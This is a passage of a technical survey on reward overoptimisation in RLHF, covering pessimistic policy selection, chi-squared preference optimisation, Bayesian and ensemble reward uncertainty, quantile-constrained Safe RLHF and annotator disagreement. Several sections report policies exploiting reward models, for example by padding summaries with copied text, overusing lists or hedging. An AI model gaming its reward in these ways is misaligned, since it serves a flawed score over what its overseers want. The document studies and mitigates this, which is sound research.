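1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood. Form a *confidence set* of all permitted weights $\theta$ with $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f$, where the width $f$ is the bound on the reward error from the section on the logistic loss. The set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$.
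2. Give each policy the lowest average reward that any $\theta$ in the set assigns to it, relative to a baseline feature vector $v$. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ denotes the average features of the policy's responses, this value is
$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\cdot\hat\theta\;-\;f\,\big\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$
3. Choose the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

The formula follows from treating the confidence set as an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, ignoring the limit on the length of the weights. A policy's score is its estimated reward minus a penalty, which is large when the policy's features differ from the baseline in directions where the comparisons provide little information.

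In the three-response example from the previous section, annotators compared response 1 with response 2 a thousand times and with response 3 once. If each response has its own weight, the penalty on the gap between two directly compared responses is $c/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons and $c=f\sqrt n$. Suppose $c=3$, rewards lie between −1 and 1, response 2 is the baseline, and response 3 won its only comparison. Maximum likelihood then puts response 1 ahead of the baseline by 1 and response 3 ahead by 2. The pessimistic values are $1-3/\sqrt{1000}=0.91$ for response 1 and $2-3=-1$ for response 3, so the algorithm correctly chooses response 1.

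### Reading the bound

Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The proof uses the three-part split of the regret. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, a policy's worst-case value is no higher than its true value, so the chosen policy's value is not overestimated. This leaves the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values, which is at most twice that policy's penalty.

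The square root bounds the reward error from the first step. This bound shrinks with more comparisons and grows with the number of features and the range of the rewards. The other factor is coverage, which involves only the best policy, so poor data on other responses do not increase the regret bound. If one comparison in 100 informs the direction that separates the best policy from the baseline, the coverage factor is 10, and reaching a given regret takes 100 times as many comparisons as with full coverage. Raising $\lambda$ makes the coverage factor smaller and the bound on the reward error larger. Where $\lambda$ cannot be zero, Zhu and colleagues suggest a value proportional to $1/n$.

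The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^\star$, so when the data cover the best policy poorly, the algorithm still does nearly as well as the best policy that they cover well. If $v$ is the average feature vector of the reference policy, that policy has a penalty of zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference policy whenever the confidence set contains the true reward.

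### The four-response example

Theorem 3.9 of the same paper separates pessimism from maximum likelihood with a single prompt and four responses. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. Responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, are compared $n-1$ times. Responses 2 and 3, which differ only in the first, are compared once. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.269$.

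When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows. The table shows the result for $n=10{,}000$ and $c=3$, assuming the second weight is estimated correctly.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Pessimistic value, baseline 3 | Pessimistic value, baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 | 0.07 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 | 0 |
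| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.36 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −4.26 |

A greedy policy chooses response 1, with a regret of 1. As $n$ grows, its expected regret approaches 0.27, because the one misleading comparison does not become less likely. The theorem's figure of 0.1 is lower because the proof includes an extra factor of one half for an event that the argument does not need.

Weight decay would have worked in the three-response example, but it fails here. It shrinks the first weight towards zero but leaves it positive, and any positive value puts response 1 above response 4. Iterative data smoothing amounts to the same penalty for linear rewards, so it fails too.

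The pessimistic rule with $v=0$, which makes response 3 the baseline, chooses response 4. With fewer than about 900 comparisons, it would have chosen response 3 and had a regret of 0.1, because the penalty on response 4 would have exceeded its small advantage over response 3. Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most $C\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$.

The last column shows how much the baseline matters. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting $v$ does not change the induced policy, which is true of a greedy policy but not always of a pessimistic one, because the penalty depends on $v$. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. In this example that is response 2, which appears in every comparison. The algorithm then chooses response 1 whichever way the single comparison goes, so its regret is 1, worse than the greedy policy's average.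 The theorem still holds, but the coverage factor of the best response relative to response 2 is about $\sqrt n$, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. The baseline has to be a policy that the data connect well to good responses.

### The minimax lower bound

No rule can do much better in the worst case. Theorem 3.10 considers all problems whose coverage factor, with $v=0$, is at most $\Lambda\ge2$. For more than six features and enough comparisons, some choice of features makes the worst-case regret of every rule at least

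$$C\,\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The proof uses $d/3$ separate prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, one of the two good responses appears in only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons, and its reward is either slightly above or slightly below the other's. The gap is too small to detect from so few comparisons, so any rule chooses wrongly on a fixed fraction of the prompts. The pessimistic rule's bound depends on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$ in the same way, so the rule is minimax up to constant factors.

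Those constants can be large because the upper bound contains a factor of $1/\gamma$ that the lower bound lacks. With the safer version of $\gamma$, this factor is about 9.5 for rewards between −1 and 1, and about 405 for rewards between −3 and 3. The result also concerns the hardest problems in the family, so it does not show how the rule compares with others on typical data. It does not show that pessimism is the only way to achieve the rate, and the family contains only linear rewards with Bradley–Terry preferences.

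### A pessimistic reward model

For a neural network, nobody can compute the confidence set. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, replace it with a penalty on poor predictions. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), looks for the reward model that solves

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big(V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+w\,\mathcal L(r).$$

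Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of $\pi$ under $r$, and $\mathcal L$ is the logistic loss on the comparisons. The reward model is trained to give the policy a low score, but a reward that contradicts the comparisons has a high loss, so only plausible rewards can be selected. The reference policy is the baseline, as $v$ was for linear rewards.

Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by considering only best-of-n policies. For a given reward model, the best such policy selects responses using that same model, so finding it requires no training. The procedure starts from an ordinary reward model. Each step generates $n$ responses per prompt, picks the highest-scoring one, and adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to the reference policy's responses while still fitting the comparisons. Any method can then optimise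 a policy against the final reward model.

Their theorem resembles that of Zhu and colleagues. Regret relative to any best-of-n policy that the data cover falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ here is the number of comparisons. The bound grows with the square of a coverage coefficient and contains a factor $(1+e^R)^2$ for rewards between $-R$ and $R$. The bound holds if the network can represent the true reward and training solves the problem exactly.

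Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1-billion-parameter models and Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge. With best-of-64 sampling, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning, with and without the KL penalty.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | With KL penalty: divergence | Without: win rate | Without: divergence |
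|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. The theorem covers only best-of-n policies, so it does not explain this success. Best-of-64 sampling has a divergence of at most about 3.2, far below 114.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Pessimism can also go into the penalty on the policy. The overestimate of a policy's reward can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^\pi}$, but the KL divergence grows only like the logarithm of the probability ratios. A policy that always gives a response of reference probability 0.001 has a coverage coefficient of 1,000 and a KL divergence of only 6.9. Huang and colleagues therefore use the *chi-squared divergence*, which is $\mathcal C^\pi-1$ up to a constant factor. For any $\beta>0$,

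$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathcal C^{\pi}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

so subtracting $\beta\,\mathcal C^\pi/2$ from the estimated reward compensates for any overestimate, except for a term that is the same for all policies.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), combines this penalty with the KL penalty and needs only a small change to DPO. In the loss as given in *SquareχPO* (2025), the logarithm of each probability ratio $u=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ becomes $u+\log u$:

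$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\big(u_w+\log u_w\big)-\beta\big(u_l+\log u_l\big)\right).$$

Suppose a response has reference probability 0.001 and an estimated reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the rare response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the policy gives it 96% of the time. Under the combined penalty, the ratio $u$ grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, and the policy gives the rare response 0.9% of the time. This keeps the policy from giving a bad response most of the time if the estimate was wrong, but it misses nearly all of the benefit if the response really was that good. $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.001 before the policy gave the rare response as often as it does under the KL penalty alone.

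Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on the coverage of the policy it competes with. For DPO and other methods that rely on KL alone, it can depend on the worst-covered policy in the family. They conclude that overoptimisation happens at least partly because the algorithms make poor use of their data. They also show that adding an imitation term to DPO's loss, which several other papers propose, does not give the same guarantee for realistic policy families. The result for χPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, where the goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average, they prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one policy.

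χPO's stronger guarantee brought no clear gain over DPO on two tasks tested by Xu and colleagues, who wrote their own version of χPO. On summaries, χPO had a win rate of 39.2% and DPO 38.8%. On a film-review task with a known true reward, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0.

### Distance in the reward model's features

A penalty can also depend on how unusual a response is in the reward model's internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model with an *information bottleneck*, an internal representation that keeps information about the preference label and discards as much other information about the text as possible. This is meant to keep the model from relying on irrelevant features such as length. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were far from the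 reference policy's responses in this representation.

Miao and colleagues base their penalty during policy training on the *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance from the average reference response measured in units of the spread in each direction. They prove that the penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the representation space. It resembles the penalty of Zhu and colleagues in the linear theory, which is also a distance from a baseline, scaled by the inverse of a covariance matrix. Their matrix describes the differences between compared responses. For a single prompt, it is twice the covariance of the responses if both responses come independently from the reference policy.

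The distance also works as a warning signal. If the reference responses follow a normal distribution in this space, the squared distance has a known distribution. Miao and colleagues flag a response if a distance at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time under this distribution, and they use the share of flagged responses to tune the training or stop it early. However, a policy that found a new kind of good answer could also produce many flagged responses.

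### Whether the KL penalty is enough

The table of reinforcement learning results gives some reason to doubt that pessimism improves on a KL penalty. An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty won 40.2% of the time, and the best pessimistic policy won 40.8%, a negligible difference. Combining pessimism with the KL penalty did worse than using either alone, which suggests that the combination was too cautious. Zhu and colleagues themselves present InstructGPT's KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism.

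Gao and colleagues' measurements weaken this defence. At a given distance from the initial policy, the true reward was the same whatever the size of the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Such a penalty can work well, but only if the designer knows how far to let the policy move.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the stopping point should depend on the data. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by more than

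$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The argument for the part with $M$ is short. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and a policy knows nothing about the rest. It can therefore do no better than the largest of about $2pM$ normal variables. With 33,000 comparisons and $p=1$, a divergence beyond 11.1 cannot raise this ceiling. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by only 37%.

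To test the formula, they labelled comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of them. They then measured the highest true reward that a best-of-n policy could reach with each trained model. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly than that it grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The theory also assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones.

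Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the true reward, which a designer does not have, so tuning a KL penalty in practice requires new human judgements of the trained policies. Pessimistic methods also need tuning, because the theoretical values for the width $c$, the weight $w$ and the $\beta$ of χPO are too conservative to use. Unless the unknown constant in the bound is small, the confidence set in the earlier case of 4,000 features and 33,000 comparisons would exclude almost no reward functions, and a policy optimized for the worst reward in it would barely differ from the baseline.

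The clearest advantage of pessimism so far is protection when the KL penalty is missing or too weak, as in the summarisation test. On the film-review task, where Xu and colleagues used only about a quarter of the usual data, their policy without the penalty scored 98.3, against 91.8 for the ordinary method with it. Both tests used small models, and a designer who can check the policy's outputs during training needs this protection less.

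## Averaging over plausible rewards

A pessimistic designer judges each policy by the worst reward that the comparisons leave plausible. A Bayesian designer instead averages over all possible rewards, weighting each by its probability. The method starts from a prior $p(r)$ over reward functions and multiplies it by the probability of the observed comparisons $D$:

$$p(r\mid D)\;\propto\;p(r)\prod_{i}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

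The result, scaled to a total probability of one, is the *posterior*. The designer then chooses the policy with the highest average value under it. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the same idea to an expert's actions instead of preference rankings.

In the example from earlier sections, annotators compared response 1 with response 2 a thousand times but with response 3 only once. Suppose the designer knows that response 1 has reward 1, and gives the reward of response 3 a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If response 3 wins its comparison, the maximum likelihood estimate of its reward is infinite, but the posterior mean is 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.91. A greedy policy based on posterior means therefore chooses response 1. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the posterior mean would be 1.60 and the policy would choose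 response 3. The choice depends on the prior because one comparison contains so little information.

### Why the variance drops out

For any policy $\pi$, the posterior average of the usual penalised objective is

$$\mathbb E_{r\mid D}\Big[\mathbb E_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]=\mathbb E_\pi[\bar r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\bar r$ is the posterior mean of the reward. The two sides are equal because the objective is linear in the reward, so the order of averaging makes no difference. The best policy is the one that would be best if the reward were known to be $\bar r$. A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 gets the same treatment as one with mean 1 and standard deviation 10. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the same for a common training algorithm. With a normal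 posterior on the last layer of the reward model, using posterior means gives back the ordinary policy update.

Selecting the highest-scoring response does not create a need for a penalty either, because a Bayesian designer with a correct prior and a correct model of the errors does not overestimate the chosen response's reward on average. In the previous section's example of ordinary random errors, the true rewards had variance 1 and the errors had variance 0.25, so the posterior mean is the score divided by 1.25. For the best-scoring of 100 responses, the posterior mean averages $2.80/1.25=2.24$, which is also the average true reward of that response.

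Penalizing uncertainty therefore needs a further reason. One is risk aversion. For example, a very bad medical answer does more harm than an equally rare good answer does good. Another is distrust of the posterior, which is always an approximation for a neural network.

### The effective reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, turn distrust into a formula. Let $p$ be the posterior distribution of the reward of one response. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$. The *effective reward* is the worst result for the designer:

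$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Q^\star$ be proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^\star)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^\star)-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q=Q^\star$. The effective reward is therefore

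$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Risk aversion leads to the same formula. A designer who trusts the posterior but has utility $-e^{-r/\beta}$ values a response with uncertain reward the same as a certain reward of $\tilde r$.

If the posterior is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, but the penalty for the change offsets half of this, so the effective reward is the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.5$, a response with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 has an effective reward of $1.0-0.25=0.75$. A response with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1 has an effective reward of $0.9-0.01=0.89$, so it ranks above the first. If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, the best penalised policy gives the more uncertain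 response 55% of their combined probability when it uses the means and 43% when it uses the effective rewards.

The order changes only when $\beta$ is below 1.2. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the penalty on moving away from the reference policy and for the adversary's cost. They acknowledge that these roles are distinct and that they equate the coefficients for simplicity. Their advice to subtract $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ without tuning the weight is therefore a convention. It does give the right units, since rescaling the rewards and $\beta$ together leaves the order unchanged.

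The formula also adjusts the reward of each response separately, so it does not account for correlation between their errors. Suppose the rewards of a policy's answers to 100 prompts each have a posterior standard deviation of 0.5. The average reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 if the errors are independent and 0.5 if they all have a common cause. At $\beta=0.5$ the effective reward subtracts 0.25 from every answer in both cases, although the common error is a much greater risk to a designer who cares about average performance.

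### When uncertainty raises the reward

Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the opposite sign. It treats the choice of a response as a problem of inference. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0, and suppose that a response with reward $r$ counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging over the posterior and applying Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior over responses, gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. The corresponding effective reward is

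$$\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\ \text{ for a normal posterior.}$$

In the example, the uncertain response now scores 1.25 and the other 0.91, and the policy gives the uncertain one 66% of their combined probability.

Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under their assumption about optimality. The bonus depends on that assumption, since the calculation at the start of this section was also Bayesian and gave no bonus. Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ is risk-seeking because an unexpectedly high reward raises the average more than an equally large shortfall lowers it. Bayes' rule supplies the posterior, but the designer's attitude to risk determines whether uncertainty should raise the reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

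### Ensembles as approximate posteriors

The most common way to obtain a distribution of rewards is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained separately. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show how all three relate to the effective reward. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary can no longer afford to change anything and the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches the minimum. The variance penalty, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$, keeps the first two terms of the expansion

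$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The later terms are zero for a normal distribution.

They are nonzero for most ensembles. Suppose four of five members give a response a reward of 1.5 and the fifth gives −1. The mean is 1, the variance is 1 and the minimum is −1.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
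|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −4.00 |

At $\beta=1$ the variance penalty is too small, because the variance is the same whether the one dissenting score is unusually low or unusually high. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is so large that the resulting reward is far below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. The full formula depends heavily on the lowest score when $\beta$ is small, and on average it overstates the effective reward when there are few members. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five members drawn from a normal distribution.

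An ensemble also needs a common zero for its scores. Comparisons don't determine this zero, so each member's rewards for a prompt may all be shifted by a different constant. If one member's constant is far below the others', the minimum always comes from that member and the rest have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison in *Helping or Herding?*, which pulls the scores towards a common centre.

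### How much ensembles help

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the same kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues ran, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed. In one version they also flipped 25% of the labels.

With best-of-n sampling up to $n=12{,}500$, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards, or penalising their variance, showed no overoptimisation. Using the mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped, as one would expect if a single member's large overestimate can still raise the average. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

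Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A small KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final reward considerably.

With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the proposed weight $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ would be 50, but Coste and colleagues found 0.5 best for best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning with $\lambda=0.1$, the disagreement between members grew by only about 20% during training, compared with a 2.5-fold increase when they used the mean. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to an adversary's coefficient of 5, or 500 times the KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so the case for tying the two coefficients together looks weak.

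Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of synthetic ones, and their conclusions are less favourable. They trained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch with different seeds, at each of three sizes, and built five reward models on each version. The 25 reward models at each size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two built on different versions of T5 picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

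They then compared two kinds of ensemble on summarising Reddit posts, with 3-billion-parameter reward models. They used a larger reward model to evaluate the best-of-n summaries against those of the initial policy.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models fitted to one pretrained T5 | 87.3% |
| Five models, each fitted to a different T5 | 90.0% |

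The diversity of the ensemble's members mattered more than the rule for combining their rewards. The mean usually did as well as any other rule, and the minimum was generally worse. During reinforcement learning, the reward given by the larger reward model, which served as the judge, still fell in some runs as training continued. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles whose members were built on different versions of T5. A second judge, which had not seen the preference data, detected more of this decline. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it probably made some of the same mistakes.

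### Errors that every member shares

Suppose member $k$ of an ensemble estimates a reward as $r+b+e_k$, where $b$ is an error common to all members and $e_k$ is its own. If these errors are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$, the average of $K$ members has an error variance of

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}.$$

The disagreement between members reflects only $\sigma_e$. With $\sigma_b=0.5$, $\sigma_e=0.1$ and $K=5$, the true standard deviation is 0.50, but the members differ by only about 0.1. At $\beta=0.5$, the effective reward then subtracts 0.01 when it should subtract about 0.25. Adding members would not help, and neither would taking the minimum score, because the lowest score also contains $b$. Training makes the problem worse, because a penalty on disagreement steers the policy towards mistakes that all members share.

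Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. About 8% of the responses in their dialogue data used lists, with no clear difference between preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning on an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses used lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Averaging did not prevent these changes because the individual ensemble members rewarded the same features.

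*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which used language models' judgments of answers as the reward, replaced a single evaluator with several different models. The reward became smoother, but as with one evaluator, it kept rising late in training while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined.

Training an ensemble with different random seeds is also a doubtful way to represent a posterior. A linear reward with a regularised logistic loss has a single best set of weights, so fully trained members would all agree, however few comparisons there were. They would agree even if another sample of annotators would have produced different weights. Training members on different random samples of the comparisons captures some of this uncertainty, but not a bias that affects the whole dataset.

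### Cheaper and newer approximations

Running five full reward models takes extra memory and computation, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises this objection to ensembles. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several linear output layers to one shared network and takes the minimum of their outputs. Sharing nearly the whole network probably leaves these outputs with more errors in common, given how much separate pretraining helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

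A Bayesian last layer needs only one reward model. It keeps the network's features $z$ fixed, puts a normal prior on the output weights, and uses the *Laplace approximation*, a normal distribution centred on the peak of the posterior, with a spread that matches the curvature there. In the example of response 3, the approximation gives a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.90, close to the exact 0.59 and 0.91. With many features, the variance of a response's reward is $z^\top H^{-1}z$, where

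$$H=\sum_i\sigma'(u_i)\,(z_{w,i}-z_{l,i})(z_{w,i}-z_{l,i})^\top+\lambda I.$$

Here $u_i$ is the fitted gap in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior. The square root of this variance closely resembles the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm. That algorithm subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, whereas the effective reward subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is a smaller penalty when uncertainty is small.

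*RewardUQ* (2026) compared the Bayesian last layer with two kinds of ensemble and with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied scores. The team trained on three preference datasets, with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested on the RewardBench benchmark. Their metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but on one dataset it did worse than an ensemble of small output networks. Both methods did considerably better when they started from a network already tuned as a reward model.

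*RewardUQ* leaves the factor $\sigma'(u_i)$ out of $H$ to save computation. A comparison with a gap of 5 then counts as much as one with a gap of 0, although it contains less than 3% as much information about the gap. A scaling factor can correct the overall size of the uncertainties but not this distortion. This matters because the effective reward relies on variances of the right size. *RewardUQ* also did not use the uncertainties to train policies, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to reward hacking.

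*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses random internal features to represent ambiguity in human preferences and random last-layer weights to represent uncertainty from limited data. Collecting more comparisons can reduce the uncertainty from limited data, but real ambiguity in the preferences remains.

The posterior can also be used to check whether an update points in the right direction. During training, a response's *advantage* is its reward minus the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures how far the last-layer weights would have to move to reverse that sign. In the Bayesian version, an advantage of 0.5 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 has a 16% chance of being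 the wrong sign. This calculation uses the variance, which an update based on posterior means discards.

### Risk across responses

A policy can be risky even when every reward is known exactly, because the quality of its answers varies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address this kind of risk in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they call cost. The existing method, Safe RLHF, limits the average cost. Suppose one policy has cost 10 in 1% of responses and 0 otherwise, and another always has cost 0.2. The first has the lower average, 0.1, but a designer worried about rare disasters would choose the second.

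One policy's costs are *stochastically smaller* than another's if, at every threshold, it is no more likely to exceed that threshold. Equivalently, each quantile $Q(q)$, the cost that a share $q$ of responses does not exceed, is no higher. Chittepu and colleagues turn this into a constraint relative to the reference policy:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

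The weights $w(q)$ express the designer's attitude to risk. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, while putting all the weight on the highest quantiles targets the average cost of the worst responses, known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

The constraint does not by itself guarantee stochastically smaller costs, because it leaves out the quantiles at which the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference policy always has cost 1, and the new one has cost 0 in 99% of responses and 50 in the rest. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 0.99, so the new policy satisfies a requirement of $\kappa=0.9$, even though it lowers the average cost by only 0.5 and its worst responses are far more harmful. Any policy that lowers the average cost by $\kappa$ also satisfies the equally weighted constraint, so the new requirement is weaker than the old one. Putting all the weight on the worst 1%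 would rule out the policy in this example. Chittepu and colleagues report that the gaps the constraint leaves out typically approach zero by the end of training.

They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three random seeds. They used the cost model to measure the share of safe responses, and GPT-4o-mini to compare the models with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests outside the training data. The *power* weighting in the table increases smoothly towards the highest quantiles.

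| Constraint | Safe responses | HarmBench: wins | HarmBench: losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – | – |
| Quantiles, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Quantiles, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Quantiles, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Equal weights brought no improvement, as comparing the two constraints would suggest. Emphasising the worst responses helped, though the HarmBench difference for CVaR is smaller than the variation between seeds. The CVaR policy also scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF, while the power weighting roughly matched Safe RLHF. The same cost model that guided training also produced the shares of safe responses, so any harm it fails to detect would be missing from every quantile.

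## One reward for annotators who disagree

The methods described so far assume that all the judgements reflect one true reward. They treat contradictions between annotators as noise, labelling errors or a sign of too little data. But annotators may also contradict each other because they want different things. Fitting one reward to all their comparisons then combines their preferences by a rule that the designer may never have considered.

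Suppose 70% of people value response A one unit above response B, while 30% value B four units above A. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. B is better on average by 0.5, because $0.7\times1-0.3\times4=-0.5$. But the share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-4)=0.517.$$

The logistic loss fits the log-odds of the pooled preference, so it puts A ahead of B by 0.07. The minority's strong preference has little effect because an annotator with a gap of 4 already chooses B 98% of the time and can hardly choose it more often. Even if the minority's gap were infinite, A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons.

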